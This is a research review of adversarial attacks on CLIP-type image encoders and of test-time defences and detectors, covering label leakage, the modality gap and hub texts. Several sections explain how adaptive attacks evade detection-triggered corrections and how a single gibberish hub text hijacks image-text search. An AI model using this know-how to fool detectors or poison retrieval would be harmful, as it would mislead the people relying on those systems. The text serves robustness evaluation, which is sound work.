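*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reduces the gap between image and text representations while training LLaVA-type models. This lowered the average rate of unsafe responses by 5.6 per cent, and by up to 16.3 per cent on one set of harmful requests. The result suggests that a smaller gap helps a language model apply its safety training to images. But the method involves retraining, and the evaluation measures whether the model answers harmful requests, not whether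 CLIP recognises an adversarial image.

*GapAttack* (2026) keeps the encoder fixed and studies how an attacked embedding's position relative to the gap affects the success of targeted attacks on downstream systems. It does not compare gaps of different sizes. An effect of position would be compatible with the proof, because the output of a language model that takes the whole embedding as input can depend on directions that have no effect on a nearest-text classifier.

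The best indirect evidence comes from FARE, which trains the encoder to keep its embeddings close to those of the original CLIP. Its gap should therefore be similar to CLIP's, yet its robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255 was more than five times CLIP's. A large gap evidently doesn't prevent an encoder from becoming much more robust to adversarial images, though a smaller gap might still help an encoder trained differently.

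## Does angular correction work against attackers who know about it?

Angular corrections often make CLIP more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. With AGC, the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP correctly classifies 93.4 per cent of attacked satellite images, but only 30.0 per cent of the clean versions. On pictures of aircraft, the figures are 56.1 and 19.9 per cent. Li and colleagues tested AGC on eight datasets with four encoders, and accuracy was higher under attack in all 32 cases.

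Accuracy against the best possible attack can never exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation budget is only a maximum and an attacker may leave the image unchanged. AGC already misclassifies 70 per cent of unaltered satellite images, for example. With ViT-B/32, its clean accuracy averages 56.7 per cent over the eight datasets, so the 82.9 per cent that Li and colleagues measured under attack can't be robustness in the usual sense. Their attack must have been far from the best one against AGC.

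CLIP scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones when a correction moves the embedding past the altered copies, but using the copies alone doesn't produce this anomaly. When Li and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over warped copies without rotating the embedding, all three Vision Transformers did worse on attacked images than on clean ones, on every dataset. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) varied the step length of AOM, the defence that uses noisy copies, on a larger CLIP model. Stopping at the average of the copies gave 62.3 per cent accuracy on clean images and 58.9 per cent on attacked ones. Going 1.4 times as far gave 53.9 per cent on clean images and 73.7 per cent on attacked ones.

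Some of AOM's excess comes from the damage that the longer step does to clean images, since plain CLIP scored 76.1 per cent on them. TTC (test-time counterattack), the defence by Xing and colleagues, is an extreme case of this damage. It adds its own perturbation to images it classifies as attacked. When applied to every image, it scored 21.3 per cent on clean images and 70.9 on attacked ones. Pushing an embedding away from its current position helps if that position is wrong but does harm if it is right. AGC's excess needs another explanation, because its clean accuracy is close to plain CLIP's.

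### How an attack can reveal the correct class

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, November 2025) proposed such an explanation and tested it. The paper's defence, also called ATAC, moves an embedding by seven times its mean drift when the altered copies agree. It shows the same anomaly, scoring 65.6 per cent on attacked images and 16.5 per cent on clean ones from Country211, a dataset of photographs labelled by country.

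The standard attack raises the model's loss on the correct label, which pushes the embedding away from the correct class whether or not CLIP originally classified the image correctly. The direction of the push therefore contains information about the label. A defence that estimates this direction and reverses it moves the embedding towards the correct class, and if it moves the embedding farther than the attack did, it can push it past its clean position.

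For example, on a circle with two classes, if the text for "river" is at 0° and the text for "road" is at 60°, the decision boundary is at 30°. If CLIP puts a satellite image of a river and one of a road at exactly the same point, 35°, it classifies both as "road" and is right about one. No classifier that receives only these embeddings could get both right.

An attack pushes each image's embedding 40° away from its label. Altering copies of the image undoes half of that movement, and the defence moves the embedding 2.5 times as far as the average of the copies.

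| | River image | Road image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean embedding | 35° | 35° |
| After the attack | 75° | −5° |
| Average of the copies | 55° | 15° |
| After the correction | 25° | 45° |
| Final prediction | River | Road |

Both predictions are now correct. The clean embeddings were identical, so the information that separates the images must have come from the attacker, who used the labels to choose the directions. The result also depends on the length of the step. Moving only twice as far as the copies would return both embeddings to 35°, and CLIP would again call both images "road". A correction that exactly undid every attack would only match plain CLIP's accuracy on clean images. The attacker's use of the labels, combined with DBD's long step, would explain why Liu and colleagues measured a robust accuracy far above CLIP's clean accuracy.

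### Changing what the attack aims for

If this explanation is right, ATAC should do worse against attacks that depend less on the correct label. Su and Balogh tested this on six datasets, with up to 4,000 images from each. One attack stopped as soon as CLIP made an error, which keeps the push short. Another used no labels and moved the embedding as far as possible from its original position. A third pushed the image towards a chosen wrong class. Su and Balogh also ran the standard attack with a far larger budget, which should make the direction easier to estimate.

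| Attack | Plain CLIP (%) | ATAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, budget 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| Standard, budget 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| Stops at the first error | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| Ignores labels | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| Aims at a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

ATAC's clean accuracy on these datasets averages 58.1 per cent. All the results fit the prediction, and the result for the larger budget is the strongest evidence for it. A budget of 127.5/255 lets an attacker move every pixel value by half of its full range, which is enough to turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Against the best attack at that budget, a classifier could do no better than give every image the same answer, which would be right for 10 per cent of CIFAR-10. ATAC scored 98.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 against the standard attack, so its score reflects how clearly that attack marks the correct class rather than how well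 the model withstands attacks.

Attacks that aim at a specific wrong class weaken ATAC because reversing their push only moves the embedding away from that class, without indicating which of the others is correct. Moving away from one wrong class still helps when there are few classes. On the two datasets with ten classes, ATAC's score against these attacks was 58 and 90 per cent of its score against the standard attack. On the other four, which have between 47 and 102 classes, it was less than 30 per cent.

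When the attack has less access to the label, average accuracy under attack no longer exceeds average clean accuracy. Su and Balogh say the excess disappears completely, but on textures ATAC still scored 49.7 per cent against the attack that stops at the first error, compared with 38.5 per cent on clean images.

They also point out that ATAC remains competitive under the altered attacks. Its 35.4 per cent accuracy against the targeted attack is slightly above the 32.6 per cent that R-TPT, the best earlier defence in their tests, averages on the same datasets. But R-TPT faced the standard attack, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Comparing ATAC with plain CLIP is fairer. The correction raises accuracy from almost zero to 35.4 per cent against an attack whose direction carries little information about the correct class, so it undoes part of the damage.

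Other defences respond differently to a change in the attacker's objective. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked TTC on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Under projected gradient descent, TTC's accuracy was 25.4 per cent when the attack aimed at a wrong class, 10.2 per cent when it ignored labels and 2.7 per cent when it lowered the image's similarity to the correct text. TTC did best against the attack aimed at a wrong class, the type that hurt ATAC most. Stronger attacks with the same three aims reduced TTC's accuracy to 6.2, 1.6 and 0.3 per cent. A defence evidently needs testing against several objectives, and a good result with one optimiser may not hold with another.

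### Images that CLIP had already misclassified

In the ReACT-CLIP paper, Malik and colleagues traced the excess to images that CLIP misclassifies before any attack. An attacker has no reason to alter these images, but earlier tests of corrections based on noisy copies attacked every image. If the correction then produces the right class, the defence gets credit for restoring a prediction that was never correct, a problem the paper calls label leakage.

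The tests covered AOM and Defend-CLIP, a version of AOM that corrects only suspicious images. The 12 datasets contain more than 140,000 test images, and CLIP misclassifies about a third of them without any attack. After an attack and a strong correction, up to about two thirds of these misclassified images were classified correctly. CLIP's clean accuracy was only 66.5 per cent, but apparent robust accuracy reached 73.5 per cent at an attack budget of 1/255 and 85.3 per cent at 16/255. A real defence wouldn't become more accurate as the attack grew stronger, so these figures don't show real robustness.

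Their control experiment is convincing. They applied the same correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first, and almost none were then classified correctly. The correction can't repair CLIP's ordinary mistakes, so the missing information must have come from the attack. When Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that CLIP had originally classified correctly, robust accuracy did not exceed 66.5 per cent at any setting.

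Leakage depends on the length of the step. With Defend-CLIP's published setting, which steps 1.2 times the distance to the copies, leakage added 3.7 points to the apparent robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. The apparent robust accuracy passed CLIP's clean accuracy once the step was about 1.4 to 1.5 times the distance to the copies. Malik and colleagues didn't test AGC, ATAC or DBD, but all three can take longer steps on attacked images, so their leakage is probably larger.

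By the published figures, at least 57.6 of AGC's 93.4 points on the satellite images must come from images that plain CLIP originally misclassified. CLIP classifies 35.8 per cent of the clean images correctly, so restoring all of those could account for only 35.8 points. Leakage can contribute much less on the easier datasets. On Caltech101, CLIP already classifies 91.4 per cent of the images correctly, so leakage can account for at most 8.6 of AGC's 97.9 points.

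Leaving out the misclassified images removes the impossible scores, but only part of the advantage. In the circle example, the road image was correctly classified at first, only 5° from the boundary. After the attack and the correction, it is 15° from the boundary, still on the correct side. The direction of the attack therefore also makes initially correct predictions easier to restore, and a different attack might not have this effect.

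ATAC's results under AutoAttack are a better measure of how much accuracy it restores. At a budget of 4/255, ATAC averaged 60.2 per cent on the six datasets, compared with 60.8 for plain CLIP on clean images, and the two figures were within three points of each other on every dataset. AutoAttack normally skips images that the model already misclassifies, which is probably why ATAC's accuracy under attack did not greatly exceed CLIP's clean accuracy. ATAC therefore seems to recover nearly all the predictions that the attack changed, as long as the attack targets plain CLIP.

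### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Su and Balogh designed two against ATAC, both with full access to its alterations, threshold and step size. One searched for images that would still be misclassified after the correction. The other tried to avoid triggering the correction. Su and Balogh also ran two adaptive attacks against TTC, including one from the TTC paper by Xing and colleagues. The table gives average accuracies across six datasets, all at an attack budget of 4/255.

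| Defence | Standard attack (%) | More harmful adaptive attack (%) | Less harmful adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 76.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| TTC | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

(Some of these published averages don't quite match the scores for the individual datasets, which give 79.7, 7.7 and 24.6 per cent for ATAC. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.)

ATAC loses about nine tenths of its robust accuracy. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Even that figure is only an upper limit, because a better attack might reduce it further. Results on single datasets ranged from 3.3 per cent on textures to 15.8 per cent on Caltech256, a collection of general objects.

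Su and Balogh describe the remaining robustness as nontrivial, and one comparison supports them. In their experiments, the adversarially fine-tuned TeCoA averaged 6.8 per cent accuracy under attack on the same six datasets at the same budget. So even against an informed attacker, ATAC was about as robust as TeCoA, and it was much more accurate on clean images, at 57.3 per cent compared with 32.5. But TeCoA had been trained on a small version of ImageNet, and training it on other data could make it a stronger competitor.

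The ATAC paper presents the time needed to attack the method as another advantage. The adaptive attacks took 0.65 seconds per image, more than four times as long as those against TTC. This is unlikely to deter attackers, who could still attack more than 5,000 images an hour on one machine.

The attack that tried to avoid triggering the correction did less harm, which fits the explanation based on labels. Pushing an image strongly away from its class tends to shift it in the same direction relative to all its altered copies, and that agreement triggers ATAC. Su and Balogh suggest that the more harmful attack succeeded because its perturbations survived the alterations better. Every correction of this kind relies on the alterations to disrupt the perturbation. If they don't, the copies point to the same wrong class as the attacked image, and the defence has no reliable direction for its correction.

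AGC relies on the same assumption, but it warps its copies at random, whereas ATAC always uses the same five alterations, so ATAC's figures may not apply to AGC. Li and colleagues tested AGC only with projected gradient descent and report no adaptive attack. Under such an attack, AGC's accuracy couldn't stay above the clean accuracy, but their results don't show how far it would fall.

Wang and colleagues did run an adaptive test on their own defence, BaP, which works differently. BaP edits one layer of CLIP's image encoder so that attacked images produce a strong response there, then changes the pixels of the images it detects. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 1/255, BaP's accuracy fell from 39.6 to 27.2 per cent when the attack also tried to avoid detection. Plain CLIP scored 0.3 per cent against the same attack.

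The figure of 27.2 per cent is probably too favourable, because the attack was designed to evade the detector but not to counter the repair that follows. The figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues weighted causing errors against avoiding detection. When they gave more weight to avoiding detection, the attack became worse at causing errors and BaP's accuracy rose to 34.7 per cent, so high accuracy under an adaptive attack may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

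Test-time defences have failed under closer examination before. In 2022, Croce and colleagues evaluated a range of defences that adapt to each image while the model is in use, most of them built on classifiers other than CLIP. None was significantly better than ordinary defences that stay fixed after training, and some made the underlying model less robust. More recently, CLIPure's high scores turned out to depend on a faulty attack.

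### Is it realistic for the defence to be secret?

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues argue that the usual test is realistic because attackers rely on publicly available models and don't know which defence a particular system uses. The ReACT-CLIP paper states the same assumption explicitly. The attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients and knows the class names and prompts, but doesn't know whether there is a defence or what its settings are. Many other papers on test-time defences for CLIP use this convention, which makes their results easier to compare.

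*Beyond False Stability* also argues that the assumption suits its method, which only adds a detection step and leaves the underlying defences unchanged. This argument is weak because an attacker who avoids detection also avoids the defence that detection would have triggered. In Wang and colleagues' test, BaP lost 12 points when the attack targeted the detector alone.

The scenario is plausible, since a company might run a public CLIP model behind an undisclosed defence and receive images that an attacker prepared using plain CLIP. Scores without label leakage are then a reasonable estimate of how many correct predictions survive. ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy is 61.0 per cent at a budget of 4/255, compared with plain CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5 per cent, which would mean that about nine in ten correct predictions survive.

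But this estimate also assumes that the attacker uses the standard attack, and keeping the defence secret doesn't guarantee that. Someone who wants CLIP to mistake a picture for one particular thing would naturally target that class, even without knowing about any defence. Targeting a class was enough to reduce ATAC's accuracy from 81.4 to 35.4 per cent.

The defence may not stay secret either. Li and colleagues and the developers of ReACT-CLIP have published their code, so an attacker who suspects a defence of this type can prepare for it. If the method becomes known, AGC's 82.9 per cent is no longer an estimate of its robust accuracy. The only firm figure is then the upper limit of 56.7 per cent, and ATAC's drop to 7.2 per cent suggests the real value could be far lower.

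## Does distance on the sphere predict which images fail?

A defence can lose to an informed attacker and still use a real geometric signal. There is good evidence that an embedding's position or movement can reveal that someone has attacked the image, and mixed evidence that it can indicate how much harm the attack will do. There is very little evidence that a clean image's embedding can show in advance how small a perturbation would make the image fail.

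### Attacked images move less under weak noise

Xing and colleagues found that a little random noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean images, an effect they call false stability. They took 100 images from each of 16 datasets, attacked them with a budget of 1/255, and added uniform noise to the clean and attacked versions. The effect appeared with noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value.

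They explain it with a first-order approximation. For an image x and weak noise n,

f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + J(x)n,

where the matrix J(x) holds the slope of every embedding coordinate with respect to every pixel value. The drift is then about ‖J(x)n‖. Because projected gradient descent follows the direction that raises the loss fastest, Xing and colleagues argue that the attacked image x′ lies where the encoder responds strongly to that particular direction. Random noise has almost no component in any one direction, so they conclude that ‖J(x′)n‖ is smaller than ‖J(x)n‖.

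The measurements are more convincing than the argument. If the noise has variance s² at every pixel value, the average squared drift is s² times the sum of the squared entries of J. The attacked image drifts less only if this sum is smaller at x′ than at x, and following a steep direction doesn't guarantee that. Even at the clean image, random noise has almost no component along the steep direction. Perhaps attacks tend to end where the encoder is flatter in most directions, but someone would have to measure this.

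The approximation also implies that doubling the noise doubles the drift of both images, so the attacked image should drift less at every noise level. In practice, the attacked image drifts more than the other at some noise levels.

### Strong noise reverses the order

In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues measured drift over a wider range of noise on eight datasets. Attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. The same reversal occurred with Gaussian noise and with strong changes of colour or geometry, at attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

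A probable reason is that weak noise leaves the attack's pattern of pixel changes intact, so the embedding stays where the attack put it. Strong noise destroys the pattern, and the embedding moves back towards where a noisy copy of the clean image would be. Its drift then includes much of the distance the attack moved it.

Suppose an attack has rotated an embedding by 60°, and strong noise then moves both the clean and the attacked version to a point 30° from the clean embedding, in a direction at right angles to the attack's path. The noise has moved the clean version by 30° and the attacked one by arccos(cos 60° × cos 30°), or about 64°. Malik and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. As they increased the noise, the attacked embeddings became steadily more similar to the clean ones, approaching the similarity between noisy clean images and the clean originals.

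Malik and colleagues turned the effect into a detector by adding uniform noise of up to 24/255 and flagging any image whose embedding drifts by more than 0.85. The detector did not flag 90.3 per cent of clean images. When it replaced the weak-noise trigger in TTC, Xing and colleagues' defence, clean accuracy rose from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent and robust accuracy stayed at about 70. Malik and colleagues chose the threshold on the same eight datasets, so these figures may be slightly optimistic. They also define drift on embeddings before normalisation, so it can include changes in length as well as rotation.

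The signal disappears in two robust, adversarially trained encoders, FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, where drift did not differ meaningfully between clean and attacked images. This may be because attacks move their embeddings less, leaving less distance to recover.

Xing and colleagues also found that adversarial fine-tuning reduces how far the embeddings of clean images drift under noise. An encoder whose embeddings drift less is therefore probably more robust, but within ordinary CLIP, an image whose embedding drifts unusually little under weak noise may have been adversarially perturbed.

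### Comparing two noise levels

ReACT-CLIP, the defence that adapts its correction to each image, measures drift between normalised embeddings, so its distances are chords of the unit hypersphere. Malik and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and then 0.05, and compared the resulting distances d_low and d_high:

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.

Neither distance alone reliably separated clean images from those attacked with various budgets, but r generally rose with the budget. Among images attacked with the same budget, r also varied, which fits the observation that a given budget moves some embeddings farther than others.

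If drift were proportional to the noise, r would be about 1.5 for every image. But about 74 per cent of clean images had an r below 0.35, so their drift grew by less than 35 per cent when the noise became 2.5 times as strong. The first-order approximation evidently fails for most clean images even at these moderate noise levels.

A detector that uses r alone confuses clean images with weakly attacked ones. Malik and colleagues therefore added a second score, which measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change when the image is slightly altered. The table shows the share of images that each version of the detector classified correctly.

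| Images | r alone (%) | r plus change in probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.2 | 95.4 |
| Attacked, budget 1/255 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| Attacked, budget 4/255 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| Attacked, budget 16/255 | 100 | 100 |

The added score depends on the class texts. The same small rotation changes the probabilities a lot if the image is near a decision boundary and hardly at all if it is far away. Knowing where the embedding lies relative to the classes, as well as how far it moves, evidently helps to recognise weak attacks.

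If attacks were rare, most alarms would still be false. With one weakly attacked image among 1,000, the better detector would flag about 46 clean images and have a 93 per cent chance of catching the attacked one. The test also included only images that CLIP classifies correctly. Images that it misclassifies may have less stable probabilities, which would add to the false alarms.

### Detection on other models

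How far an embedding moves when its image is altered also separates clean from attacked images on ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text, sound and three other kinds of data in one space. *GapAttack* compared the embeddings of 100 images with those of copies altered in six ways, including compression, blurring and flipping. The average cosine similarity between an image and its copies was 0.91 for clean images, an angle of about 24°. Under two kinds of attack, it was 0.38 and 0.32, or about 68° and 71°.

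All six alterations showed a clear difference between clean and attacked images. After flipping, similarity to the original was 0.97 for clean images and 0.40 to 0.44 for attacked ones. A change of perspective reduced it to 0.84 for clean images and 0.21 to 0.31 for attacked ones. The attacks had a budget of 32/255, eight times the 4/255 common in tests of CLIP, so weaker attacks may not stand out as clearly.

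A detector can identify some attacks from an image's position alone, without altered copies of the image. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to detect attacks on four other image classifiers. Its detector computes an image's cosine similarity to ten descriptions, such as "An image with noise". It learns how these similarities normally vary from 200 clean images, and combines the similarities into one score.

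The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. The last column averages over seven attacks, most with a budget of 8/255.

| Classifier under attack | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.933 |
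| DeiT-Small | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.850 |

The detector is much weaker against the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, which search for very small perturbations. Krakover and colleagues found that these perturbations tend to follow the edges of objects in the image, while those from the other attacks look more like noise. The detector therefore seems to pick up noisy texture rather than classification errors. Its performance also depends heavily on the choice of descriptions. "A noisy image" failed to separate clean from attacked images, although it means nearly the same as a description that worked.

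The attacks in this experiment weren't designed to move CLIP's embeddings. Someone who attacks CLIP itself chooses where the embedding ends up and could try to avoid the suspicious region. More generally, none of the attacks used to measure these detection rates accounted for the detector. When Su and Balogh's attack avoided triggering ATAC's correction, accuracy under attack fell to about a third of its previous value.

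### A detector that uses the distance to the boundary

Random noise and altered copies give no guarantee, but one is possible if we know how far an attack can move a classifier's scores. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that an attack that can change an image only slightly can't push it far past the decision boundary.

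Suppose a perturbation of length at most ε changes the prediction from class y to class k. Before the attack, k scored no higher than y. If the classifier has Lipschitz constant L, the perturbation can raise k's score relative to y's by at most cLε, where c is a fixed number. After the attack, k's score therefore exceeds y's by at most cLε, and it exceeds the runner-up's by no more than that. A detector that rejects every image whose top two scores differ by cLε or less will catch every successful attack of length at most ε, whatever method the attacker used.

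This is the angle-over-Lipschitz bound applied from the other side of the boundary. If an attack within the budget could make the model misclassify a clean image, that image's own lead must also be at most cLε, so the detector has to reject it. At a budget of 4/255, the detector would have to reject nearly every image that ordinary CLIP classifies correctly.

The true L is usually unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each image. This lets the detector accept more clean images, but the guarantee holds for only some attacks. On a VGG16 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every successful attack within the budget, and the guarantee covered 62 to 82 per cent of those attacks.

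With a Vision Transformer and a perturbation length of 0.1, the detector caught all the attacks and rejected only 3.6 per cent of clean images. That length is very small, since changing every pixel value by a single step gives a length of 1.52. On CIFAR-10 with a length of 0.5, one version of the detector rejected 93.6 per cent of clean images. When the classifier was adversarially trained, that detector rejected 32.2 per cent and still caught at least 99 per cent of attacks. So when many clean images are easy to attack, the distance to the boundary can't distinguish them from attacked images.

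### Similarity to an attacker's target

Some attacks try to make an image resemble a particular text, such as "A photo of a" followed by a wrong class name. The cosine similarity between the attacked image and that text seems an obvious measure of success. *GapAttack* tested this measure by recording the results at several levels of similarity in four systems that use ImageBind's embeddings.

Zero-shot classification chose the target class for every image by the time the similarity reached 0.5. The other three systems wrote a caption, generated an image or searched a collection of 1,000 photographs. A caption or generated image counted as a success if the target class was among the ten closest of 1,000 classes, and a search counted as a success if its top result showed the target class.

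| Similarity to the target text | Captioning (%) | Image generation (%) | Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 | 24 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 38 | 57 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 69 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 81 | 62 |

*GapAttack* stresses that success doesn't always increase with similarity. In this table, however, the only decrease is in captioning, from 48 to 45 per cent, a difference of three images out of 100. Success in image generation and search rose at every level shown. Captioning success clearly levelled off, but these figures don't establish that it falls.

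Tests on CLIP with 350 images give somewhat better support. Two attacks had their highest captioning success at similarities of 0.5 or 0.6, in tests that went up to 1. But an image that never reached a given similarity counted as a failure at that level, which exaggerates any decline in success at higher similarities.

The geometry explains why classification fails so early. If an attack raises the similarity to a wrong text (the target) to 0.5, a rival text with a similarity of 0.8 to the target gains only 0.4 from the same component of the embedding. The target then leads by 0.1, more than three times the earlier example image's margin, unless the rest of the embedding also raises the similarity to the rival.

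Captioners and image generators use the whole embedding, not only its similarity to the target. Two attacked images can each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the target, which is an angle of 60°, and still be up to 120° from each other. The two attacks would be equally successful by this measure, but a captioner could describe the images quite differently.

The position of attacked images relative to the image and text groups also matters. *GapAttack* scored each CLIP embedding by its similarity to the average text embedding minus its similarity to the average image embedding. Ordinary images score about −0.46 and the target texts about 0.52. Attacked images with the same score as ordinary images misled two captioners in 57 and 65 per cent of cases, while those scoring 0.49, close to the texts, misled them in only 36 and 39 per cent.

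A third captioner, trained on text embeddings, was also easier to mislead from the image side, with 72 per cent success compared with 57. This makes it doubtful that the other two, which learned from images, were easier to mislead from that side because they work best on embeddings that look like their training data. In the ImageBind tests, attacked images with controlled positions also did better at all five similarity levels in the table, by 2 to 11 points in captioning and 3 to 13 in image generation. The effect on search was mixed.

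Similarity to the target predicts classifier failures well, but it predicts failures in systems that generate text or images only roughly. Even this prediction depends on what happens to the image after the attack. When *GapAttack* compressed the attacked images as JPEGs, average captioning success over the five levels fell from 39 and 45 per cent for the two kinds of attack to about 23 per cent for both.

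### Predicting failure from a clean image

An attacked image's embedding already reflects the attack, so a prediction has to use the clean image's embedding. Testing whether distance predicts which images fail would mean comparing each clean image's angle to the decision boundary with the smallest perturbation that changes its class. None of the CLIP experiments described so far does this. Li and colleagues' correlation for AGC compares kinds of augmentation rather than individual images, and tests at a fixed perturbation budget record only whether the attack changes an image's class.

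Some evidence comes from ordinary classifiers, where Xu and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that images with larger clean margins are harder to attack. The share of images rejected also fell from 93.6 to 32.2 per cent after adversarial training, which suggests that a robust classifier keeps more clean images at a safe distance from the boundary. But that distance is relative to the classifier's sensitivity, so the result doesn't show that the margin alone would have predicted the improvement.

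For CLIP, a wide angle isn't enough to protect an image at the usual attack budgets. In the ReACT-CLIP tests, only about one in twenty of the images that CLIP ViT-B/32 classified correctly survived an attack with a budget of 1/255, and about one in a thousand survived 4/255. Even the widest angles in these datasets rarely protect an image at 4/255, a budget that lets each pixel value change by up to four steps.

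Angles might still predict which images fail first. Let A be an image's angle to the boundary, and S the rate at which the most harmful perturbation rotates its embedding towards the boundary as the budget grows. As long as that rate stays roughly constant, the smallest successful budget is

ε* ≈ A / S, so log ε* ≈ log A − log S.

How well A predicts ε* therefore depends on how much S varies between images. If A and S are independent and their logarithms vary equally, the angle explains half of the variation in log ε*, but it explains only a fifth if log S has twice the standard deviation of log A. The angle could be useless if images with wide angles also tend to have sensitive embeddings. Malik and colleagues observed unequal displacement at the same budget, which suggests that S varies, but they don't report how much it varies between images.

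The missing experiment would use a few thousand images that CLIP classifies correctly. For each image, it would record the angle to the nearest boundary with any rival class and the smallest budget at which any of several strong attacks succeeds. Most of these budgets would be below 1/255, so the images would need finer pixel values than ordinary image files allow. Each measured budget would be an upper limit on ε*, because a better attack might succeed with less.

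One regression could then predict log ε* from log A alone, and a second could add log S. If the approximation holds, the coefficients in the second regression should be close to 1 for log A and −1 for log S. The increase in explained variation would measure how much the encoder's sensitivity adds to what the angle predicts.

Measuring S by dividing the angle by the smallest successful budget would make the prediction correct by definition. An independent estimate could use the slope of the margin at the clean image, or the rotation towards the boundary at a budget too small to change the class. Drift under random noise would be as poor a substitute for S as it is for L.

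The analysis should also treat each dataset separately. A dataset with many similar classes will have small angles and may also contain images to which the encoder is unusually sensitive. Pooling such datasets could produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them.

Running the same test on several encoders would show whether the angle also explains why some models are more robust than others. FARE would be especially useful, because its clean embeddings should be close to CLIP's. If an image has nearly the same angle in both models but needs a much larger perturbation to fail in FARE, the angle can't explain the difference between them, even if it predicts which images fail first within each model.

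### Hubs are vulnerable because of where they lie

Position on the sphere does reveal a weakness in the case of hubs, which are embeddings unusually close to many unrelated ones. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) identifies, for each of ten CLIP-type models, a single meaningless text that often matches photographs better than human captions do.

For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the hub text scored higher than the human captions on 78.6 per cent of MS-COCO images. Across all ten models, the figure ranged from 52 to 90 per cent. Deguchi and colleagues found the texts using other MS-COCO images, so nocaps, a separate dataset of captioned photographs, is a fairer test. On nocaps, the hub texts scored higher than the human captions on 35 to 71 per cent of images. Models that agree well with human judgements of captions were also vulnerable.

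The hub text is only slightly closer in angle to the images than the human captions are. On MS-COCO, the ViT-B/32 hub text had an average cosine similarity of about 0.34 to the images, compared with 0.30 for the human captions, or angles of roughly 70° and 72°. Because CLIP's image-text similarities fall in a narrow band, a two-degree advantage is enough to outrank many correct captions.

The best possible hub is the unit vector with the highest average similarity to all the images. If m is the mean of the normalised image embeddings, the average similarity of a unit vector v to the images is v·m. This is largest when v points in the same direction as m, where it equals the length of m, about 0.69 for CLIP's images. The hub text's average similarity is 0.34, about half the maximum, so either the text encoder can't produce an embedding close to the ideal hub or the search didn't find a suitable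 text.

Still, in a three-dimensional projection of the embeddings, the hub text lay outside the group of other texts and closer to the centre of the images. Deguchi and colleagues suggest that hubness may be related to the modality gap. Ordinary texts lie far from the images, so a text partway across the gap is more similar to almost all images than ordinary texts are.

This position affects search. Deguchi and colleagues added the hub text to a collection of captions and used images as queries. With ViT-B/32, the share of MS-COCO images whose top result was a correct caption fell from 50.5 to 44.2 per cent. For the worst-affected model, it fell from 70.4 to 41.1 per cent. Adding a randomly chosen caption instead had no measurable effect on the top results. With 1,000 copies of the hub text in the collection, ViT-B/32's first 1,000 results contained only 52 per cent of the correct captions,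 compared with 99 per cent without the copies.

A language model could probably filter out such texts because they are gibberish, though Deguchi and colleagues warn that a strict filter might also remove legitimate texts full of technical terms. An angular check could instead flag any text with an unusually high average similarity to a varied set of images, whatever its wording.

A hub text near the centre of the images should be most similar to the images with high conformity, Levi and Gilboa's measure of closeness to the mean. Whether such an image fails also depends on how well its own caption matches it, so conformity alone may not reliably predict failure. One could test this directly on the images where the hub text scores higher than the human captions.

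Position along the gap predicts another kind of hub more clearly. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved CLIP's images and class texts towards each other along the raw gap vector g until their means coincided. Like the other raw shifts, this favours some classes over others. The part of the score change that depends on the class text t is −½ g·t before rescaling, so classes whose texts lie farthest from the images along the gap gain the most.

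Sato and colleagues compared −g·t with the predictions on ten datasets. Its rank correlation with the number of images assigned to a class after the shift averaged 0.74. Its correlation with the number of previously correct images wrongly assigned to that class averaged 0.78. Both correlations were positive on every dataset. The final scores used rescaled embeddings, so −g·t is only an approximation, but it predicts well which classes the misclassified images will be assigned to.

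These errors come from moving the embeddings, not from attacking the images, but they suggest that closing the gap might not fix hub texts. In a system that ranks by straight-line distance, shifting all texts along the raw gap vector should weaken a hub text of the kind Deguchi and colleagues found, but it can also turn texts at the far end of the gap into new hubs.
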